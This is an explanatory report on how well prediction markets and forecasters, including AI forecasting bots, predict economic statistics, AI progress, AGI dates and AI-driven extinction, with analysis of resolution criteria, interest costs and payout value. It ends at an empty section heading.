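Economists publish forecasts of the same official statistics that people bet on, so the two can be compared directly. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with Bloomberg's consensus of economists. For headline inflation, the median forecast implied by Kalshi's prices missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's consensus, but the difference is only weakly significant. The paper found no significant difference for unemployment or core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

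On the day of every Federal Reserve meeting, the interest rate that Kalshi traders considered most likely was the one the Fed chose, whereas interest-rate futures missed by 0.01 percentage points on average. The difference comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut. About five months ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of professionals in a New York Fed survey. Diercks and colleagues found the full range of Kalshi's probabilities fairly well calibrated, though Kalshi somewhat overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment.

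Kalshi's forecasts were roughly as accurate as the experts' in a field with abundant data, professional traders and a new result to forecast every month. Its prices also change within minutes of news, while surveys come out at intervals. Markets are harder to compare with Metaculus because they share few questions.

### AI forecasters catch up

AI systems and people answer the same questions. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they had a Brier score of 0.081 on a leaderboard kept by the Forecasting Research Institute, better than the 0.101 of the AI model GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched them by July 2026.

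Metaculus has reached a similar result. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme that gives leading models a fixed prompt, runs tournaments for outside developers' bots, and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

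The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, is a noisier test. Each season has about fifty questions, such as whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026 people finished first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's bot was in 40th place. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in that contest, the first time any AI had won. Results that vary this much between seasons depend partly on luck, but AI systems are now clearly among the best forecasters.

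People disagree about how much better the bots can get. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that trained people already forecast geopolitical events nearly as well as chance allows, so AI will not do meaningfully better. If they are right, the tie between bots and trained people should last. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the answer will become fairly clear within a year or two, because the bots would soon be well ahead if they kept improving at the recent rate.

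### AI systems that trade

Some of these systems already trade for profit. At a prediction market conference in 2026, a start-up founder told Scott Alexander, who believed him, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. AI's advantage over good human traders may be mostly speed and diligence. A person might spend hours finding a wrong price and then correct it with a few thousand dollars, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

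The founder said he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. If so, these systems should be making prices more accurate. A study described by the Jerusalem Post offers some indirect support, finding that prices move closer to the eventual result when skilled traders make up more of the activity. It also found that most big winners were lucky, since only 12% of them beat a benchmark built from 10,000 random simulations of their trading. One founder's fortune is therefore weak evidence about AI traders as a group.

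The bias on Kalshi was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, and Whelan, in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, expects such biases to keep declining. However, Polymarket's temperature contracts still seemed to overprice late favourites in July 2026. Either AI traders had not reached those markets, or the apparent profit was too small to cover trading costs.

### The record on AI questions

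The large studies of exchange prices do not report results for AI contracts separately. The nearest category is Polymarket's Tech section, where Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the usual bias. When they counted each contract equally, long shots lost 21% and favourites gained 0.8%. When they pooled the money, the loss on long shots was similar but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. AI can be only a small part of the Tech section, because the $260 million spent on Tech contracts by March 2026 is about ten times Asterisk's total for AI trading on both exchanges.

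The weekly contracts on the leading model are weak evidence of whether traders can anticipate a large change in what AI can do. A trader who always expects last week's leader to stay on top could be right for months and then miss an important release. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a Scientific American article that covers bets on AI among others, reports that researchers question the accuracy of markets on scientific subjects.

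During the summer Metaculus Cup, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win, and one did. This miss alone proves little, but most other recent errors about AI were in the same direction.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and expected much less progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress, despite being more bullish than most. He predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they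 reached 94% by September.

Superforecasters and survey respondents usually state probabilities without risking money, so their errors are not errors in market prices. A trader who saw that AI was moving faster than everyone thought could have profited by correcting an exchange's price, but could not have corrected a survey. It is hard to tell whether traders did so, since few exchange contracts covered the same questions. Traders read the same news as everyone else, and the 15% forecast on Metaculus suggests that pooling many opinions does not remove a shared underestimate.

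Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters in predicting the course of AI. This suggests that general forecasting skill does not carry over fully to AI.

### From thousands of short questions to one long one

Prices on an exchange may be less reliable for AI events several years away than for the thousands of contracts on which they have been well calibrated, because most of those contracts were very short. In the sample that Bürgi and colleagues studied, the most common life of a market was 24 hours. Kalshi opened in 2021 and the Polymarket records in these studies begin in 2022, so none of the contracts with known outcomes can have run for even five years.

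It is also unclear which subject's record should apply to AI. Using Le's slopes for trades more than a month before closing, and setting a to zero, the 10-cent price would imply a probability of about 2% if AI contracts behave like those on politics, 5% if they behave like those on cryptocurrency, and 11% if they behave like those on entertainment. Le's model predicted poorly on subjects it had not been fitted to, so the data cannot establish which of these is right. A question that runs for years may also behave differently from one that runs for two months.

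Long questions can also bias the record of settled contracts. A contract on AGI by 2040 can settle early only as Yes, so for many years a record of such contracts would include those that settled as Yes and leave out those heading for No.

Alexander faced a similar choice with AI forecasters. He asked two of them for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. He rejected these forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the first answer that challenged his plans. His reason is good, but it applies equally to forecasts he would have welcomed.

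Even a long record on AI itself would be less informative than it looks. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out. If events forecast at 60% really happen 70% of the time, it takes about 84 questions before the gap is twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. That assumes the questions are independent. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, the questions are worth only about

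n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions are worth about five, and a thousand are still worth about five.

The exchange studies have the same problem on a larger scale. When Le accounted for many trades concerning the same event, the standard errors became roughly 50 times larger. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so 2,500 trades gave about as much information as one independent observation.

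Errors in AI forecasts are likely to be correlated because so many answers depend on how fast the models improve. A forecaster who underestimates that pace will be too low on mathematics benchmarks, company revenue and a bot's chance of winning the Metaculus Cup. The many misses in Todd's scoring may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence that forecasters underestimated progress between 2025 and 2026. They do not show that forecasters will underestimate progress over the next five years, especially if they have since raised their estimates. A run of successes would deserve the same caution, since one lucky guess about the pace could produce all of them. More benchmark questions would add little evidence, but questions about new laws, chip supply or accidents would add more because they depend on more than how fast the models improve.

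## What markets on AGI dates and AI progress measure

In early 2025, the four main forecasting platforms were asking different questions about AGI. Polymarket traders put 27% on OpenAI announcing AGI that year and Kalshi traders put 24% on the same event, while Manifold's bettors put 14% on AGI existing. On Metaculus, the median forecast was that an AI system would pass a list of tests around the middle of 2030. Each figure is a forecast of whether or when one set of criteria will be met, and the choice of criteria for AGI can move the date by many years.

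### A list of tests, a definition and an announcement

The well-known Metaculus question on general AI is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a LessWrong post, reproduces its criteria. A single system must be able to:

- pass for human in a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it
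- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a large exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting only its first answer to each

By early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the exam, and the programming problems and the model car looked furthest from being met. AI has since improved so much at programming that the car is probably the main obstacle. An AI that could do every office job but could not build the model Ferrari would leave the question open. The question could also resolve yes for a system that isn't AGI. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator judging that the system that settles the Metaculus question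 falls short of AGI, though only seven people had traded.

The system must also be "tested, and publicly announced", so somebody has to run the tests. In early 2025 most of the best models had no published score on the exam or on APPS. If APPS contains enough faulty problems, no system can reach 90% on it. The date on Metaculus therefore depends partly on the quality of an old benchmark and on whether anyone still uses it.

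Manifold's yearly series has one market for each deadline. Its standard for AGI is much looser and requires no robot. The system must be one that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". This is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but someone must judge whether a system meets it, so bettors are also forecasting that person's judgement.

The exchange contracts resolve without anyone judging the system. Kalshi's contract, as described on Solflare's trading page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, with OpenAI itself as the source. A premature announcement from OpenAI would count, but AGI built by Google, or built by OpenAI and kept quiet, would not. In early 2025, OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the term. Under its agreement with Microsoft at the time, Microsoft would reportedly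 lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

A price on an announcement is compatible with very different beliefs about AGI. In April 2026 Kalshi's contract for an announcement before 2030 stood at 44%. One trader might think that OpenAI has a 50% chance of building AGI by then, that it would announce a real AGI 80% of the time, and that it would make the claim 8% of the time without one:

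0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 8% = 44%

Another might give AGI only a 20% chance and have a lower opinion of OpenAI's restraint:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 35% = 44%

Both would consider the contract fairly priced.

### How the forecasts have moved

OpenAI announced no AGI in 2025, so the contracts that had traded at 27% and 24% resolved No. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release also resolved No. Manifold's bettors did not accept anything that appeared in 2025 as AGI either. Late that year, The Information reported that they thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, and that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026. Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 was still 15% in April 2026.

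The Metaculus criteria have stayed the same since 2020, but the median date has moved by years in both directions. The table also includes an easier question about "weakly general" AI.

| When users made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
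| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 4 April 2030. The forecast date then moved later by more than three years, stayed there until at least mid-2026, and came back. The most recent estimate, from after 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030, 11 days later than in February 2025. The expected wait has shrunk from about five years to less than three and a half. The three-year swing is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. When the median was November 2030, forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036.

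Stricter criteria can make the forecast date much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts, including one from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026, the panel's median was 2050, while the Metaculus median was about 2033. The panel's date was later even though its test, unlike the Metaculus one, does not include a robot. Different people answered the two questions, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so, as Lee points out, there is nothing to score it against.

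Some websites average these forecasts. In May 2026, one average of Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi had a median of 2031 and an 80% range of 2027 to 2043. The questions it combines are settled in different ways, by a task involving a model car, a bettor's judgement or a company's press release, so it is hard to say what event the average predicts for 2031.

### From a series of prices to a distribution of dates

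Markets with the same criteria but different deadlines are more informative together than alone, because the difference between two prices is the implied chance that the event happens between their deadlines. In early 2025, Manifold's series gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029.

| Period | Calculation | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 14% |
| 2026 and 2027 | 47 − 14 | 33% |
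| 2028 | 57 − 47 | 10% |
| 2029 or later, or never | 100 − 57 | 43% |

The chance of AGI arriving from 2026 through 2028 was 57 − 14 = 43%. The cumulative chance passed 50% about three-tenths of the way through 2028, so the median was roughly April 2028.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a forecast should change when a year passes without AGI. After 2025, the 14% assigned to that year is removed and the remaining 86% is scaled up to 100%. If bettors had learned nothing else in 2025, their chance of AGI before 2029 should have become 43/86 = 50%, and their median should have moved about eight months, from April 2028 to the end of December 2028. The Metaculus median moved by more than three years during 2025, so its forecasters must have responded to more than the fact that AGI didn't arrive that year.

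In April 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 15% chance of an AGI announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If no announcement comes in 2026, the implied chance of one in 2027 is 11/85, or 13%. If none has come by the end of 2027, the chance over the following two years is 18/74, or 24%, which is again 13% a year. If traders expected AGI at a particular time, the annual chance would be higher around then. One would expect a constant annual chance if traders thought an announcement was possible in any year and had little idea which.

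Subtracting one price from another also magnifies errors. If the two prices behind Manifold's 10% for 2028 were each wrong by up to three points, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Exchanges can avoid this by selling a separate contract for each range. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for example, one contract covers $1.5 to $1.75 trillion (65.5%) and the next covers $1.75 to $2 trillion (18%). Even then, the displayed probabilities look more precise than the market is. Buying Yes on all seven ranges would have cost about $1.11, although at most one can pay $1.

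Sometimes a later deadline in a series has a lower price than an earlier one. Suppose "AGI before 2027" trades at 30 cents and "AGI before 2028" at 26. These prices are inconsistent if the criteria are the same, because AGI before 2027 is also AGI before 2028. A trader could buy Yes on the later deadline for 26 cents and No on the earlier one for 70 cents, for a total cost of 96 cents. If AGI arrives before 2027, the Yes pays $1. If it arrives after 2027 or never, the No pays $1. If it arrives during 2027, both pay. The trader therefore makes at least 4 cents.

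Such a gap usually persists because traders don't think 4 cents is worth the fees and the wait, or because they have updated one price after news but not the other. In either case, the prices are too imprecise to subtract year by year. The two contracts may also have slightly different criteria. If so, there is no guaranteed profit, and the contracts don't belong in the same series.

### Do the "weak" and "general" dates fit together?

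Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets easier requirements. The system must pass a simpler conversation test, score 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. The question was still open well into 2026, and by then the median had moved to September 2027.

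Some of the delay probably comes from the tests themselves. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a training set that covers much of the public internet probably contains more. AI developers also have little reason to train their best language model to play a video game from 1984.

Later in 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, 38 months apart. But on a separate question about the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence, the median was 28. The LessWrong post had reported the same mismatch earlier, when the figures were 57 and 26 months. According to the post, the separate question mentioned superintelligence but used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question, though what counted as weak AGI was unclear.

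The mismatch may not be a contradiction, because subtracting one median from another doesn't always give the median difference. For example, a forecaster might consider three scenarios equally likely.

| Scenario | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |
| Median | 2028 | 2033 | 2 years |

The forecaster's median dates are five years apart, but their median estimate of the gap between the dates is two years. These forecasts are consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. With means, the two figures are equal, and here both are three years.

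Forecasters did not rate general AI likelier than weak AI by any of the dates Metaculus displays, which would have been more worrying than the mismatch. They gave weak AI a 25% chance by September 2026, 50% by September 2027 and 75% by November 2029, and general AI reached those levels in 2028, 2030 and 2036. Even the reverse order would be possible, because the requirements for general AI don't include the Atari game required for weak AI. Some of the mismatch is probably due to neglect. Only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,800 and 1,900 for the other two, and a commenter on the post noted that people easily forget to update old forecasts.

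### The best model of the month

Contracts on which company has the best model at the end of the month settle much sooner. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* reproduces the rules of one such contract from 2025. The winner is the company whose model has the highest score from Arena's voters at noon Eastern time on 30 November. If two models tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

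The rules also require "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, to be off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* has the same rules, except that the adjustment is on. The same votes could therefore produce different winners in the two markets, because voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers is adjusted for only in Accrue's.

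A lead on Arena can be very small. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1,527 points. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, had 1,511, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. By the formula, Gemini would beat Muse Wonder in 52% of votes and Fable in 53%. A week earlier, the top two models, both Google's, were four points apart, which IT之家 treated as a tie because the gap was within the margin of error. The contract pays the full dollar for a lead of even one point, regardless of the margin of error.

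The ranking supports Asterisk's complaint that these votes are a poor measure of ability. In the second week of November, Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top eight while its successor Opus 4.8 was 27th. A week later, Opus 4.6 had the same score as the much newer Fable 5.2. Either Anthropic's models had barely improved over several versions, or voters did not reward the improvements.

The favourite changes with the test used. In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026). Kalshi has a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table on 31 December 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its problems so that models cannot memorize the answers. In late August, Anthropic was the favourite in that market at almost 60 cents, and Google's best model was 16th in the table,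 according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight forecasters gave OpenAI 37% and Anthropic 35%. They also gave 9.5% to companies that Kalshi had not listed, and if one of those won, all nine contracts would pay nothing. That was a realistic possibility, since the fifth-placed model belonged to Abacus.AI, which had no contract.

All these contracts are about how companies rank against each other. One company wins every month even if no model has improved since the last, and a huge advance that every company makes at once need not change the odds. Questions about scores are better evidence of progress, at least until models approach the maximum. In 2026, Metaculus users expected the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027, which leaves little room for that question to measure further progress.

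### When the wording and the plain meaning come apart

In December 2025 *TIME* magazine named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year, and bettors argued over which contracts had won. The title went to people rather than the technology, though a bet on "AI" seems right in spirit. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote of token holders, while Kalshi has no formal system for them, according to interest.co.nz.

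A contract on AGI could run into the same trouble as Polymarket's contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Zelensky had vowed to dress in military style until the war ended, and traders bet more than $100 million on when he would break the vow. Under the rules, the outcome depended on a consensus of credible reporting. When he wore a dark jacket to the Pope's funeral in 2025, most news organizations did not describe it as a suit, and the token holders voted No. He kept wearing similar outfits, and over the following months journalists began to call them suits. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the contract first resolved to Yes on 1 July and changed to No after a dispute. Voters had to choose between following their earlier decision and following the press, and Astral Codex Ten describes them switching sides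 several times. A menswear writer thought that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't see it as one.

The clothes had changed less than the words people used for them, and the same could easily happen with AGI. Journalists and researchers who decline to call one model AGI may use the term a year later for a slightly better one because others have started to. A contract that depends on what people call AGI is therefore partly a forecast of how their use of the term will change. Kalshi's contract has a similar problem. If OpenAI's chief executive remarked in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, the rule as quoted does not specify whether that would count as an announcement.

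Precise criteria reduce this risk, but they can also make a contract settle on a wrong figure. Kalshi once had a contract on the size of the Oscars audience, to be settled when a major news source published the number. *The New York Times* published a preliminary figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day, and Kalshi paid out on the first. Kalshi's LiveBench contract likewise ignores any revision after the deadline, so a scoring error found on 1 January would not change the result, even if it had put the wrong company first.

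Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* resolves to Yes only if an AI performs at expert level in at least five fields, works independently over several days and has wide recognition from credible researchers or major laboratories. A company's unsupported claim about its own product doesn't count, though it would settle Kalshi's contract. If it is unclear at the deadline whether AGI exists, all bets are cancelled and refunded. Ten traders had put the chance at 50%. Because of the refund, that figure applies only if the answer turns out to be clear. If there is a 40% chance that it won't be, the same price implies a 30% chance that the market will resolve to Yes.

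## Prices when the outcome changes what winnings are worth

A price matches a probability only if a dollar of winnings is worth as much to a trader as a dollar staked. For a contract on tomorrow's weather, the two are worth nearly the same. A contract on AGI may take years to pay out, and by then AGI may have made money less useful or left nobody alive to collect the winnings.

### The cost of waiting

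Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years, and a trader is certain that it won't. Selling Yes at 10 cents is the same as buying No at 90 cents, and No will pay $1 in four years. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, that future dollar is worth only 85.5 cents today. The trader therefore gains by selling only if Yes trades above

1 − 1/1.04^4 = 14.5 cents

People who are certain the event won't happen have no reason to bet against it at any lower price. Long shots can stay overpriced for years even if well-informed traders know it, which is one source of the favourite–longshot bias.

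Traders who are less certain also do best to stay out at some prices. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should buy Yes below 4.3 cents (0.05 × 85.5) and sell it above 18.8 cents (100 − 0.95 × 85.5). The gap between the two prices is 14.5 cents whatever the trader believes.

Within that range, long shots tend to end up overpriced. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, attributes the explanation to the economist Werner Antweiler. If a contract worth 20 cents sells for 18, a buyer of Yes expects to earn 11%. If it sells for 22, a buyer of No pays 78 cents for something worth 80 and expects to earn only 2.6%. Traders will therefore correct a price that is too low much sooner than one that is too high. Favourites tend to end up underpriced for the same reason, so waiting for the payout pushes all prices towards 50 cents.

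Polymarket traders could bet on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No shares traded at about 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance that he would return, but a trader who bought No had to lock up money for most of the year to earn about 4.2%.

Gebele and Matthes looked for the same discount across Polymarket, in contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. In 154,298 daily prices, the gap between price and outcome grew by about 6 cents for each extra year until settlement. They then used the contracts priced closest to $1 to estimate the annual return traders demanded for waiting. The average was between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on the method, and correcting for it removed 48% to 88% of the growth in the gap. Some of the apparent discount may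 reflect traders' reasonable doubt about the outcome, because the study left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining favourites look safer than they did at the time.

Polymarket can release some of the locked money when several contracts belong to one event and only one can win. Suppose it listed four companies that might announce AGI within four years, plus a fifth option for "none of them". A trader who holds No on all four companies is sure to receive at least $3, because at most one company can win. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the four No contracts immediately for $3 and a Yes contract on "none". At 4% interest, each company's Yes price can then be too high by only about 3.6 cents. But the four errors still add up to 14.5 cents, so anyone who sums the companies' prices to estimate the chance of an announcement will be off by that full amount.

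### Interest on open positions

Exchanges can also pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, when its *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. By December 2026 the rate was 3.5%, and only US users with an average balance of at least $250 could get it. At that rate, a trader who could get 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point a year, which lowers the 14.5-cent threshold to about 2 cents. The threshold remains much higher for people who would otherwise buy stocks. Someone who expects 10% a year from the stock market, roughly its long-run average, would not sell a four-year long shot below about 22 cents, compared with 32 cents if Kalshi paid nothing.

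Polymarket pays a 4% "holding reward", but only on selected events. In March 2026, 13 events qualified, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so contracts about AI earned no reward. Gebele and Matthes warn that a selective reward could make prices on other events less accurate. A trader who holds both Yes and No on an eligible event earns 4% at little risk, and may then demand a higher return before locking up money in anything else. They found no clear evidence of this in recent data. They also found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is consistent with interest improving prices, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

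Interest on positions is too recent for anyone to have tested it on many long contracts, so Maresca simulated the markets. Each had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece and private evidence about an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. The event was either four days or two years away, and only some markets paid interest. Without interest, the longer wait increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points. Antweiler's theory, extended to this set-up, predicted about 6 points, and an earlier study of the exchange Intrade had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in contracts with more than 100 days to run. Paying interest removed about 83% of the 0.72-point increase. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders invested in the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% in four-day markets.

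The increase in participation is probably the more reliable result, because the simulated traders had better information than anyone has about AGI. Each saw 200 random draws from the true probability, so even a few active traders could set an accurate price. Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders because they rarely took part in pilot runs. In a real market on AGI by 2040, cautious people with relevant knowledge may stay away.

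### When AGI changes the value of a dollar

Interest compensates traders for waiting, but not for a change in what money is worth to them. Let m(E) be the value to a trader of one extra dollar if event E happens. A Yes contract bought at price π gains 1 − π if E happens and loses π if it doesn't. The trader breaks even when the gain and the loss are equal, after weighting each by its probability and by the value of a dollar in that outcome. Solving for the price gives

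price = P(E) × m(E) / average m

where the average covers both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 40% chance and expects it to halve the value of a dollar. The average m is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, so the most the trader should pay is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 25 cents.

An extra dollar would be worth less to people AGI had made rich. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. (People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, which is why some researchers look for evidence of AI timelines in interest rates.) But a translator who expects to lose work to AGI might value an extra dollar twice as much afterwards. If the translator also puts the chance of AGI at 40%, they could pay up to 57 cents for the contract, because it would serve as insurance.

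Correcting an actual price can therefore give a probability above or below it. Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 was 44%. If traders expected money to be worth half as much with an announcement as without one, that price would correspond to a 61% chance. If they expected money to be worth twice as much, it would correspond to 28%.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that before the end of 2033, US output per person would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the published terms, states that these odds imply a 20% chance. The terms adjust all payments for inflation, but not for how rich the winners have become. With logarithmic utility, someone who bets on the boom and becomes 15% richer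 in it needs a chance of about 22% to break even. Someone who owns AI shares and becomes three times as rich needs a chance of 43%.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The value of his side of the bet depends on how much such a charity could do with another $40,000 during an economic explosion, which is hard to guess. The bettors keep their money until the bet settles and rely on each other's reputations. This avoids the cost of locking money up but leaves some risk that the losers won't pay.

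### Markets on human extinction

For extinction, m(E) is zero, so the formula gives a price of zero whatever the probability. Holders of Yes can never collect, because no one would be alive to be paid, and holders of No win in every future where anyone survives.

Actual prices are well above zero, mainly because of the long wait. In June 2026, a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, according to Accrue. A trader certain of survival could buy No at 86 cents and receive 100 cents in 2100, a gain of 16% over 74 years, or 0.2% a year. At 4% interest, Yes could trade as high as 94.5 cents before it was worth selling. Neither side has much to gain from correcting the price, so it mostly reflects what people on Manifold believe or want to express. Someone may still buy Yes hoping to resell it at a higher price, but that is a bet on future opinion on Manifold.

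Some of these markets could never pay a winner. Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, describes one that asks how AI will kill everyone if it does. The favourite answer was a "slow squeeze" in which AI gradually monopolizes resources, which ranked above an engineered pandemic. A commenter pointed out that markets like this are polls in which people with more mana get more votes. They may still be interesting as polls.

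Scoring on Metaculus has the same problem. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1% will outscore one who puts it at 10% in every future where anyone can read the scores. The table compares the Manifold market with three Metaculus questions, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), another by lbiii (2024), and Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

| Question | Platform and date | Forecast | Participants |
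|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 814 |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | Metaculus, October 2025 | 1% | About 1,800 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people before 2100 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | Not given |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus, 2024 | Median 1%, mean 13.2% | 70 |

Manifold's figure for extinction by AI alone is 14 times the Metaculus figure for extinction from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, and Metaculus publishes something close to a median, which a small group with very high estimates hardly affects. Among the 70 people who estimated the chance of extinction after AGI, a group like this raised the mean to 13.2%, while the median stayed at 1%. Forecasts on the main extinction question had a similar spread. When 1,285 people had answered it, Metaculus showed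 a range from 0.1% to 8% around 1%.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. A 2% chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction only if at least half of those disasters leave survivors in 2100. In the comments on a Manifold market about extinction before 2030, one user multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weak AGI to extinction after a population collapse, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. Metaculus's direct forecast for the whole century was 1.4% at the time. The user thought the true product should be even higher because the steps are correlated. The user also noted that the Manifold market on extinction from any cause was trading below the one on AI wiping out humanity, which makes little sense because extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI.

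The rule that nobody can collect has exceptions. For example, the 2030 market counts only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, the market would resolve Yes and the uploaded winners could claim their mana. Probably few people bought Yes for this reason.

### The survival bias in other prices

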